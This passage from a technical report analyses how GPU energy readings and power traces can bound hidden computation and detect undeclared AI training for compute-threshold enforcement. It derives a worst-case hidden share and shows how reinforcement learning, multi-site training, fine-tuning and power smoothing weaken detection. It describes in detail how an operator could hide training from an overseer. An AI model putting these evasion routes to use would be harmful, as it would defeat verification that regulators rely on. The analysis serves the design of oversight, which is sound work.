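The hidden share, β, is the largest fraction of the machine's capacity that could have gone to undeclared computation, given the energy reading. Kimpson and colleagues derive it from two limits.

The first is spare energy. Suppose the operator declares C_dec operations. The overseer does not know how much energy each one used, only that it was between r_lo and r_hi. An honest operator might have had the highest cost per operation and the highest overhead, so the overseer has to accept any reading up to

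r_hi × C_dec + E₀,hi

A cheat whose declared work and overhead both cost as little as possible can use the difference for hidden work. If each hidden operation costs at least r_hid, the number of hidden operations is at most

C_hid = [(r_hi − r_lo) × C_dec + ΔE₀] / r_hid

where ΔE₀ is the difference between the highest and lowest overhead. Dividing by C_max, the number of operations the machine could perform in the declared format over the same period, gives

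C_hid / C_max ≤ s × h + b

Here h is the declared share of capacity, C_dec/C_max. The slope is s = (r_hi − r_lo)/r_hid, and the intercept is b = ΔE₀/(r_hid × C_max).

The second limit is spare machine time. The declared work takes up at least a share h of the period, which leaves at most 1 − h for hidden work. If the chip runs the hidden format γ times as fast as the declared one, then

C_hid / C_max ≤ γ × (1 − h)

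Hidden work has to satisfy both limits, so β is the smaller of the two:

β(h) = min[s × h + b, γ × (1 − h)]

More declared work makes the expected energy more uncertain, which raises the first limit, but it also leaves less machine time, which lowers the second. The operator chooses h, so the overseer has to plan for the worst case. This is normally where the two limits meet:

β = γ × (s + b) / (s + γ), at h = (γ − b) / (s + γ)

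### The worst case on an A100

In the main example, the declared work uses 16-bit floating-point numbers (fp16) and the hidden work uses 8-bit integers (int8). Each declared operation consumes between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ of energy.

To find the range of the overhead, Kimpson and colleagues measured the card in five idle states. It drew as little as 62.9 watts before any program had loaded and as much as 96.2 watts just after heavy work. With a 5% allowance for meter error at each end, the range is 41.2 watts wide.

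They measured how much energy undeclared work uses by adding more and more int8 multiplications to a ten-second window with a fixed amount of declared work. Each additional operation raised the energy by about 0.53 pJ, and they used the lower confidence limit of 0.51 pJ. The energy per additional operation is lower than the average per operation because the average includes idle power, which the card would have drawn anyway.

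An A100's published capacity is 312 trillion fp16 operations a second, and it can run int8 twice as fast, so γ is 2. These values give

s = (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 ≈ 2.14

b = 41.2 / (0.51 × 312) ≈ 0.26

β = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26) / (2.14 + 2) ≈ 1.16

The worst case occurs when the declared work uses 42% of capacity, or 131 trillion operations a second. That work could draw anywhere from 144 to 287 watts. The 143-watt difference plus the 41 watts of uncertain overhead could power about 361 trillion hidden operations a second, nearly three times the declared rate. β can exceed 1 because it is the ratio of hidden int8 operations to the machine's fp16 capacity, which is lower than its int8 capacity.

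Even this weak bound requires the overseer to know the number format as well as the power draw, because the measured energy per operation ranges from 0.786 to 19.5 pJ across the five formats. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the overseer can confirm the declared format by other means.

If the hidden work also has to use fp16, β falls to 0.66, because each hidden operation uses at least 0.76 pJ and runs no faster than a declared one. This figure is more relevant to hidden training, since Kimpson and colleagues think that a frontier model would very probably be trained in a 16-bit format and that int8 would not be viable.

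### How much a real run hid

The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that all the energy requirements take the values most favourable to the cheat at once, which may not be possible in a single run. To find a lower limit, Kimpson and colleagues ran pairs of ten-second tests with the same declared work and nearly the same total energy, but only one test in each pair included hidden int8 operations. They counted the hidden work as undetected if that test's energy was no more than three standard deviations above the honest average.

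| Declared share of capacity | Undetected hidden work, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.19 |
| 15% | 0.29 |
| 21.6% | 0.41 |

At 21.6%, the formula allows 0.72, so the actual run reached a little over half of the limit. Above about 24%, the test programs did not fit in the ten seconds because they ran more slowly than the chip's published peak. For a meter combined with a format check, the true worst case on this hardware is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

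The 0.41 is a gap in what the meter can rule out, but it isn't an example of hidden training. The hidden operations used about 0.54 pJ each, close to the energy needed to multiply zeros, which computes nothing useful. In a separate experiment, Kimpson and colleagues ran an int8 version of one layer of Pythia-6.9B, a trained language model, on real text, which used at least 2.53 pJ per operation. At that rate, the energy that ran 0.41 of a machine would run only about 0.09.

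### What would tighten the bound

Kimpson and colleagues calculate how far β would fall if the overseer knew more or could assume more about the hidden work. Each row of the table keeps the conditions in the rows above it.

| Added condition | Effect on the formula | Worst-case β |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer confirms the declared number format | Starting point | 1.16 |
| The overseer observes the clock speed and where the data are stored | Not calculated | No figure |
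| The overseer re-runs the declared work and measures its energy | Range of declared cost falls from 1.09 to 0.05 pJ | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as the tested language-model layer | Minimum hidden cost rises from 0.51 to 2.53 pJ | 0.071 |
| The card was in use throughout, never cold | Range of overhead falls from 41.2 to 31.3 watts | 0.059 |

No overseer can yet meet the second condition, on which every figure below it depends. When an overseer re-runs the declared work on its own chip, the energy it measures applies to the operator's chip only if both chips ran at the same clock speed and voltage. If the operator's setting is unknown, voltage alone could change the energy used by a factor of about 1.5, and β stays near 1. Re-running the work would then add almost nothing to what the format check had already achieved. The card could report its clock speed in a form that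 the operator can't falsify, the site could lock its clocks, or an external sensor might measure them, but none of these methods is ready for use.

If the overseer knew the clock speed, re-running the work with the original data would remove the uncertainty about data values, but small differences between the two chips would remain. Kimpson and colleagues repeated their measurements on three more A100s, and the results agreed to within 2–3%. They assume a difference of 0.05 pJ per operation, which gives a β of 0.34. A difference of 0.2 pJ, which they consider for chips from different manufacturers, would give about 0.54.

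The operator would also have to let the overseer re-run its work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests doing this in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak information, which could require new hardware or very strict security. According to the paper, some of the information could be as sensitive to a government as the location of its nuclear weapons.

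The fall from 0.34 to 0.071 depends on an assumption about the cheat that the overseer can't check with a meter. The assumption is partly reasonable, because multiplying zeros is harmless. But the 2.53 pJ figure comes from only two versions of one model's layer, and other useful work could use less energy. An overseer who made this assumption but did not re-run the declared work would get a β of about 0.40 from the same formula.

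At the bottom of the table, uncertainty about overhead makes up about 70% of what remains. If the overseer had a trustworthy reading of it, β would fall to 0.030.

### Comparison with legal thresholds

Kimpson and colleagues do not extend their result from one chip to a data centre. As a rough illustration, suppose that β is the same for each of 10,000 A100s, which run for 90 days. Their total capacity is

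10,000 × 312 × 10^12 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 2.4 × 10^25 operations

Multiplying this by β gives the amount of hidden work that the energy readings could not rule out.

| Case | β | Hidden operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Declared format confirmed, hidden work in int8 | 1.16 | 2.8 × 10^25 |
| Declared format confirmed, hidden work in fp16 | 0.66 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| Share hidden in the ten-second tests | 0.41 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
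| Declared work re-run, hidden work in int8 | 0.34 | 8.2 × 10^24 |
| Declared work re-run, hidden work in fp16 | 0.23 | 5.6 × 10^24 |
| All conditions met | 0.059 | 1.4 × 10^24 |

These figures use the chip's published peak speed. At the speeds Kimpson and colleagues' programs reached, the first row would fall to about 1.7 × 10^25.

The European Commission's *Article 51* gives the EU's threshold as 10^25 floating-point operations. Int8 operations use integers, so the fp16 rows are the better comparison. An overseer that had confirmed the declared format could not rule out a hidden run of up to 1.6 times the threshold. If it could also re-run the declared work at a known clock speed, the largest hidden run it could not rule out would be a little over half the threshold.

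If all the conditions are met, hidden work at this site would take about 21 months to reach 10^25 operations. But the amount that can be hidden grows with the number of chips, and the legal threshold is the same for every site. At a site with 100,000 A100s, even a β of 0.059 would allow 1.4 × 10^25 hidden operations in 90 days.

Energy readings are much less useful for enforcing lower thresholds. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German trade article, says the EU treats a sufficiently versatile model as general-purpose if it exceeds 10^23 operations. The smallest figure in the table is 14 times that. The same article cites an Austrian regulator's estimate that Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, which is more than any figure in the table.

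The EU threshold may rise. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to exceed it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. A higher threshold would be easier to check from energy use, because the uncertainty would be smaller relative to the threshold.

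### From one card to a data centre

All these values of β come from one GPU model, the A100. Kimpson and colleagues took the energy readings from the chip's own counter, and NVIDIA publishes no accuracy figure for that counter on the A100. They could trust the counter in their own laboratory, but an inspector would need an external meter that measures energy, and their current probe does not measure it.

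A facility meter would also record cooling power and power-supply losses, which add to the uncertain overhead. If this added 40 watts of uncertainty per chip, the worst-case β would rise only from 1.16 to 1.28, but the 0.059 would nearly double to 0.11. The tightest bounds are therefore the most likely to loosen by a large factor in a real data centre.

Baker and colleagues point out a further problem with mixed hardware, which is that one energy reading may fit several kinds of work, each with a different number of operations. In their example, one server could have done 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, and a second could have done 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator claims to have run 100 of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second, but actually swaps the jobs and runs 200 of each, so half the operations are undeclared. The overseer could prevent this by accepting only explanations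 that use the hardware efficiently.

The formula for β uses only the total energy. If r and P₀ can change freely from moment to moment, a detailed power trace puts no tighter limit on the number of operations than the total does. Real chips can't change their power arbitrarily, so a more detailed model might give a tighter bound. Separately, the rhythm of training can help show what kind of work ran.

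### Counting chip-hours instead

The overseer could also count how many hours the chips were active and check whether the declared work explains them. This avoids having to know the energy per operation. Baker and colleagues describe the calculation:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the declared work achieves. It can range from below 1% to around 90%, but training runs commonly reach about 50%.

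The 10,000 A100s in the example would be active for 21.6 million chip-hours over 90 days. If the operator declares 10^25 operations and the overseer assumes the chips ran at 50% of peak speed, the declared work accounts for 17.8 million of those chip-hours. The remaining 3.8 million would be enough for about 2.1 × 10^24 hidden operations. But an honest operator whose programs reached only 41% of peak speed would have needed all 21.6 million chip-hours for the declared work.

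The overseer can also err by assuming too low a utilisation. Suppose the declared work would fill every hour at 50%, but the operator's programs reach 60%. The operator could finish in five-sixths of the time and use the remaining sixth for 2.4 × 10^24 hidden operations. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest assuming the best utilisation achievable in practice and helping honest operators to reach it.

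Recomputation is a problem for the energy method in particular. Training programs often recompute intermediate results during the backward pass to avoid storing them. A run that repeats its whole forward pass performs about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, so it needs a third more computation for the same training. An operator could claim to be recomputing and use the extra operations for hidden work. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the recomputation an overseer will accept, though a strict limit would make honest training considerably less efficient.

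## Training that leaves a weak or unfamiliar trace

Most of the tests described so far look for training that repeats a short step at a fairly steady rate, with every chip taking part in every step. Developers also train in other ways to save money or time, or because they need to protect the electricity grid. These methods make training harder to recognise, whether or not an operator is using them to hide it.

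### Reinforcement learning

After a language model has learned from existing text, developers often improve it through reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems and learns from its scores. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) divides each training step into three phases. The model first generates answers to a batch of prompts, using prefill and decode as in serving. A program or a second model then scores the answers, which takes very little time. Finally, the chips run a backward pass and update the weights.

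Reinforcement learning still includes an optimiser update, but the update can be a small part of the work. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured the energy used to develop Olmo 3, a family of open language models, on NVIDIA H100s. During reinforcement learning, the chips that generated answers drew about 600 watts each. A separate group of chips updated the weights and drew only 130–220 watts each on average, because they spent about 75% of the time waiting for answers. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, generation used 87% of the energy of the last training stages. Morrison and colleagues call generation "functionally identical" to large-scale serving.

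The steps can also be very long. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports timings for two models trained with reinforcement learning in two stages. The step lengths for the first stage can be calculated from that stage's total running times.

| Model and stage | Length of one step | Share of time spent generating |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, first stage | About 1.1 minutes | 37% |
| 30 billion parameters, first stage | About 1.6 minutes | 23% |
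| 8 billion parameters, second stage | 7.7 minutes | 81% |
| 30 billion parameters, second stage | 14.8 minutes | 87% |

A 14.8-minute step repeats about 0.001 times a second, far below the lowest rate that Kimpson and colleagues' facility detector searches for, 0.3 times a second. If the overseer samples a random five-minute window of that run, there is about a 53% chance that it contains only generation. The other windows include part of the update phase, where forward and backward passes may briefly produce a faster rhythm. Nobody appears to have tested a detector on such a run.

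A recording of several hours might show the slow cycle. In the second stage, the larger model's answers averaged about 3,700 tokens, but some ran to the limit of 16,384, and waiting for these took up most of the time. The chips should therefore fall idle one after another towards the end of each generation phase, so the site's power would dip and then recover. Serving should not produce this cycle, because there is no reason for its requests to run out at regular intervals. The pattern is only an expectation, and it would be weaker in a run like Olmo 3's, where some chips generate while others update.

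Energy-saving software could change the pattern again. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a controller that chooses separate clock speeds for generation and training while the job runs. The power level of each phase could then differ from the one an overseer had learned to expect.

Current probes could recover the missing signal if they were on the right chips. If one chip in ten updates the weights, ten probes placed at random have a 65% chance of including at least one of them. Network records may be more practical, because the updated weights have to reach the chips that generate answers. A full copy of a model with 32 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, is 64 gigabytes, and an ordinary serving cluster has little need for a new copy every few minutes.

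The overseer could also check whether the answers leave the building. Answers served to users do, but those used for reinforcement learning can stay inside. Finding that answers stay inside isn't conclusive either, since evaluating a model or generating training data for later use would look the same.

### Sites that rarely exchange updates

Developers can let several groups of chips train separate copies of the model and merge the copies only occasionally, instead of combining gradients at every step. This suits sites with slow connections between them.

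Suppose several sites train a model with 400 billion parameters, each step takes six seconds, and the sites exchange 16-bit copies of the weights every 500 steps, or 50 minutes. Each copy is 800 gigabytes, so sending one every 50 minutes requires an average of about 2 gigabits a second. Sending one at every step would require more than 1,000.

Each site still has its own step frequency and optimiser updates, so the methods for a single site should work as before, though on a smaller run. But the sites no longer share a rhythm, so Chaudhary and colleagues' method, which looks for data centres whose power moves together, would have much less signal to detect. If the sites stop computing while they exchange weights, their power would still dip together every 50 minutes, for about a minute over a link of 100 gigabits a second. Developers have an incentive to avoid this pause by computing during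 the exchange.

The signal weakens further if the groups within a site also run independently. If each chip's power swings by 255 watts, 1,600 chips running in step swing by 408 kilowatts. If they instead form 100 independent groups of 16, their swings partly cancel, and the total varies by only about 41 kilowatts, spread over many frequencies. Electrical current probes would still record each chip's updates.

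These are calculations, and nobody seems to have published power measurements of such a run. Kimpson and colleagues restrict their detector to synchronous training and did not simulate asynchronous training. Ansari notes that workload classifiers become less accurate when training is spread over several providers, but gives no figure.

Network records would show the large periodic transfers, and comparing records from several sites would show that they match. But rules based on network speed could miss the connection between sites. The rescinded US order required providers to report clusters with networking above 100 gigabits a second and computing power above 10^20 operations a second. Two sites joined by a much slower link might count as separate clusters under such a rule.

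### Fine-tuning below a permitted size

Fine-tuning adapts a finished model and may need only a few chips for a few hours, but each chip can still produce a strong signal. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a dataset of GPU power recordings, shows short bursts of high power during forward passes and longer, more variable backward passes. When the program saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model so far, power falls to near the level of a GPU that is active but has no work. Continuous serving alternates between prefill and decode without these large, regular drops. An overseer could therefore look for checkpoints as well as training steps.

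Fine-tuning is hard to detect at a facility meter when the job is small. In the model that Kimpson and colleagues use, fine-tuning completes 0.3–0.7 steps per second, and power drops between phases by 80% of its peak (680 watts per chip), compared with 30% for large training runs. The power of an eight-chip job would swing by about 5.4 kilowatts, roughly a third of the 15 kilowatts by which 10,000 independent serving chips vary in the earlier example.

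Adding up energy use won't detect jobs this small. Fully fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens takes about 4.2 × 10^19 operations, or 29 hours on a single chip that performs 400 trillion operations a second. Even with the smallest hidden share in the previous section's example, more than 30,000 such jobs could go undetected in the energy readings.

A rule may allow fine-tuning up to a certain size, so the overseer also has to tell a small job from a large one. The step frequency doesn't show a job's size, and jobs of different sizes can produce the same power swing. A swing of 102 kilowatts could come from 400 chips that each drop by 255 watts, or from 150 that each drop by 680. Kimpson and colleagues think measuring a run's size would require knowing its total energy, which gives only a weak bound on computation.

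Low-rank adaptation trains few weights, so its optimiser updates are shorter. On one H200, Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier still detected 94–100% of undisguised training across models it had already seen, and a third of those recordings were of low-rank adaptation. The shorter update is therefore little problem when the overseer has a fast probe on the right chip and the job runs continuously.

Memory use is another possible clue. Rahman and Tajdari include it among the nine readings they collect each second. With common settings, full fine-tuning needs about 12 bytes per parameter for weights, gradients and optimiser values, while serving needs 2 for the weights. For an 8-billion-parameter model, that is 96 gigabytes instead of 16. But serving software often reserves most of the remaining memory for users' conversations, and low-rank adaptation needs few gradients or optimiser values. A record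 of the job's chip-hours and starting model would be more useful for judging the job's size.

### Steps longer than the recording

Training from scratch can also have steps too long for the detectors. *EasyRider* includes a power trace of a large training job whose deepest dips come about 22 seconds apart. A five-second recording would usually miss them. Gargiulo and Kulp did not test this case. They shortened accumulation cycles to 1.06–1.24 seconds to fit them into their recordings.

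A step gets longer if the developer uses a larger batch on the same number of chips, but there is a natural limit to this. Kimpson and colleagues use a standard model in which an update based on a batch of B examples makes a fraction

B / (B + B_noise)

of the progress of an update based on unlimited examples. B_noise measures how much the gradients differ between examples. The number of examples needed to reach a given quality is then proportional to B + B_noise. If B equals B_noise, doubling the batch means that training needs 50% more examples. Developers therefore have a reason to avoid very large batches, though they may still accept steps of 20 seconds.

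In principle, the overseer can record for longer. Kimpson and colleagues' detector uses 16-second frames, each of which holds about five cycles at the lowest frequency in its range. A frame that holds five cycles of a 22-second step would have to last 110 seconds, so a five-minute recording would contain four overlapping frames and an hour would contain 64. For the 14.8-minute steps of reinforcement learning, the overseer would need about a day to get as many frames as the original detector gets in five minutes.

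It's unclear how well this would work, because other things also vary slowly. Cooling equipment switches on and off, jobs start and finish, and demand for serving changes. The simulated serving was designed to test a detector of faster rhythms, so the overseer would need recordings from a real site to set a threshold.

### Power smoothing and the position of the meter

Large power swings can damage generators and other grid equipment, so operators have good reason to smooth them. The effect on detection depends on whether the smoothing happens between the meter and the chips or inside the chips.

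*Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) presents a 10-kilowatt power supply that stores energy in the rack. It supplies power when the chips' demand rises and absorbs power when demand falls, without changing the training software. The team built one from about $3,500 of parts and tested it with a training load. *EasyRider*, from the same group, puts the cost at less than 1.25% of the price of a rack of NVIDIA GB200s, so cost alone is unlikely to prevent wide use.

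In the *EasyRider* prototype, the power drawn from the grid can change by at most 10% of the rack's rating per second. The battery's control equation implies that the share of a rhythm's swing that gets through to the grid is

1 / √(1 + (2πf / β)²)

where f is the frequency of the rhythm and β is the permitted rate of change, here 0.1 per second (not the hidden share). At one step per second, only 1.6% of the swing gets through. For a rhythm with one cycle every 22 seconds, it is 33%. Smoothing of this kind therefore hides short steps much better than long ones.

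Even 1.6% of the swing may be measurable at a large site. The 50,000-GPU job in *EasyRider* swings by 28 megawatts, so about 0.45 megawatts would remain. If every rack has the same equipment, the fast fluctuations from serving shrink too, so training might still stand out. But the overseer would have to adjust the detector, because the equipment weakens a rhythm of 1.7 cycles per second nearly six times as much as one of 0.3. Nobody has tested the detector with such a power supply.

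Kimpson and colleagues suggest a better solution, which is to place the meter between the energy store and the accelerators, where the swing is still at full strength. The overseer could also meter the store itself, since it has to charge and discharge in time with the training steps. If the store is inside a rack, this means a meter in each rack instead of one for the site.

| Where the smoothing happens | Where the overseer could still measure the rhythm |
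|---|---|
| Battery at the site's grid connection | On the supply to a hall or rack, or on the battery |
| Battery in the rack's power supply | Between the supply and the chips, or on the battery |
| Capacitors that cover dips of up to 60 milliseconds | At the rack or site, since one-second rhythms are too slow for them |
| Extra computation on the chips | Possibly nowhere with a slow power meter |

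The last method is already in use at a Meta data centre with 83,000 GB200s, described in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026). A program on each chip runs meaningless calculations when the training job leaves the arithmetic units free, and can draw nearly 800 watts per chip. In the paper's measurements of a training job across the site, the program removed the power pulses and slowed the job by less than 3%. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026), a review of such methods, describes a similar "power burner" mode in NVIDIA's firmware, which makes power fall more gradually when a job ends.

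Moving the meter closer to the chip is unlikely to recover the full power swing, because the chip itself draws steadier power. A fast current probe might distinguish the filler from the forward pass or the optimiser update, but this is untested. The network should still carry gradients at each step, so traffic records could show the rhythm of the training steps.

The filler also makes it harder to calculate the total computation. In the earlier example, an extra 40 watts of uncertainty per chip nearly doubled the tightest bound on hidden work, and this program can draw many times that much power. The overseer would need a reliable record of how much filler ran. Otherwise, an operator could attribute the energy used by real work to the filler.

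### Does the distinction still matter?

These developments call into question whether rules should distinguish between training and serving at all. If a model improves mainly by generating answers and learning from the best ones, most of the computation behind a new model will look like serving. The same is true of distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's answers. A rule that restricts training but not generation might cover only a small part of the work that makes models more capable. The boundary could also become arbitrary if a company serves users during the day and trains on their conversations at night.

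The available figures support this only in part. *CantoneseLLM v2* reports 1,697 GPU-hours for the main reinforcement-learning stage, compared with 327 for three other kinds of training combined, but the project started from existing models. Most of the computation for Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model was still ordinary training. Morrison and colleagues put its initial training on text at about 1.05 million GPU-hours, while the last stages of the reasoning version took fewer than 97,000. Frontier companies may divide their computation differently, but these figures don't show how.

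Training also differs physically from inference, because a model can't learn without updates to its weights, however much it generates. Reinforcement learning still requires these updates, though it may confine them to fewer chips and shorter periods, which makes them harder to find.

An overseer can respond to the convergence argument by checking declared work instead of trying to recognise training. The overseer then needs only a recording of the work the tenant declared, not a general boundary between training and serving. This avoids errors like the one Kimpson found, where a classifier that had learned from disguised training labelled all of his declared prefill as training.

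However, the declared-work check can miss the part of reinforcement learning that generates answers. If a tenant declares that it serves a model and secretly uses the same model to generate those answers, the work on the generating chips matches the declaration. The check should flag the chips that update the weights, if the overseer monitors them. To find the undeclared generation, the overseer would have to compare the amount of work with users' requests.

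Another option is to limit total computation, whatever its purpose, so that a developer could not avoid the limit by moving work from training to generation. But this would also restrict companies that only serve a popular model, unless the rule set separate allowances for serving, which would again require distinguishing training from serving. Total computation would also be difficult to measure. The energy per operation probably depends more on data movement in decode than in the matrix multiplications that Kimpson and colleagues measured. Energy readings may therefore become a less reliable measure of how many operations ran as generation takes up more of the computation.
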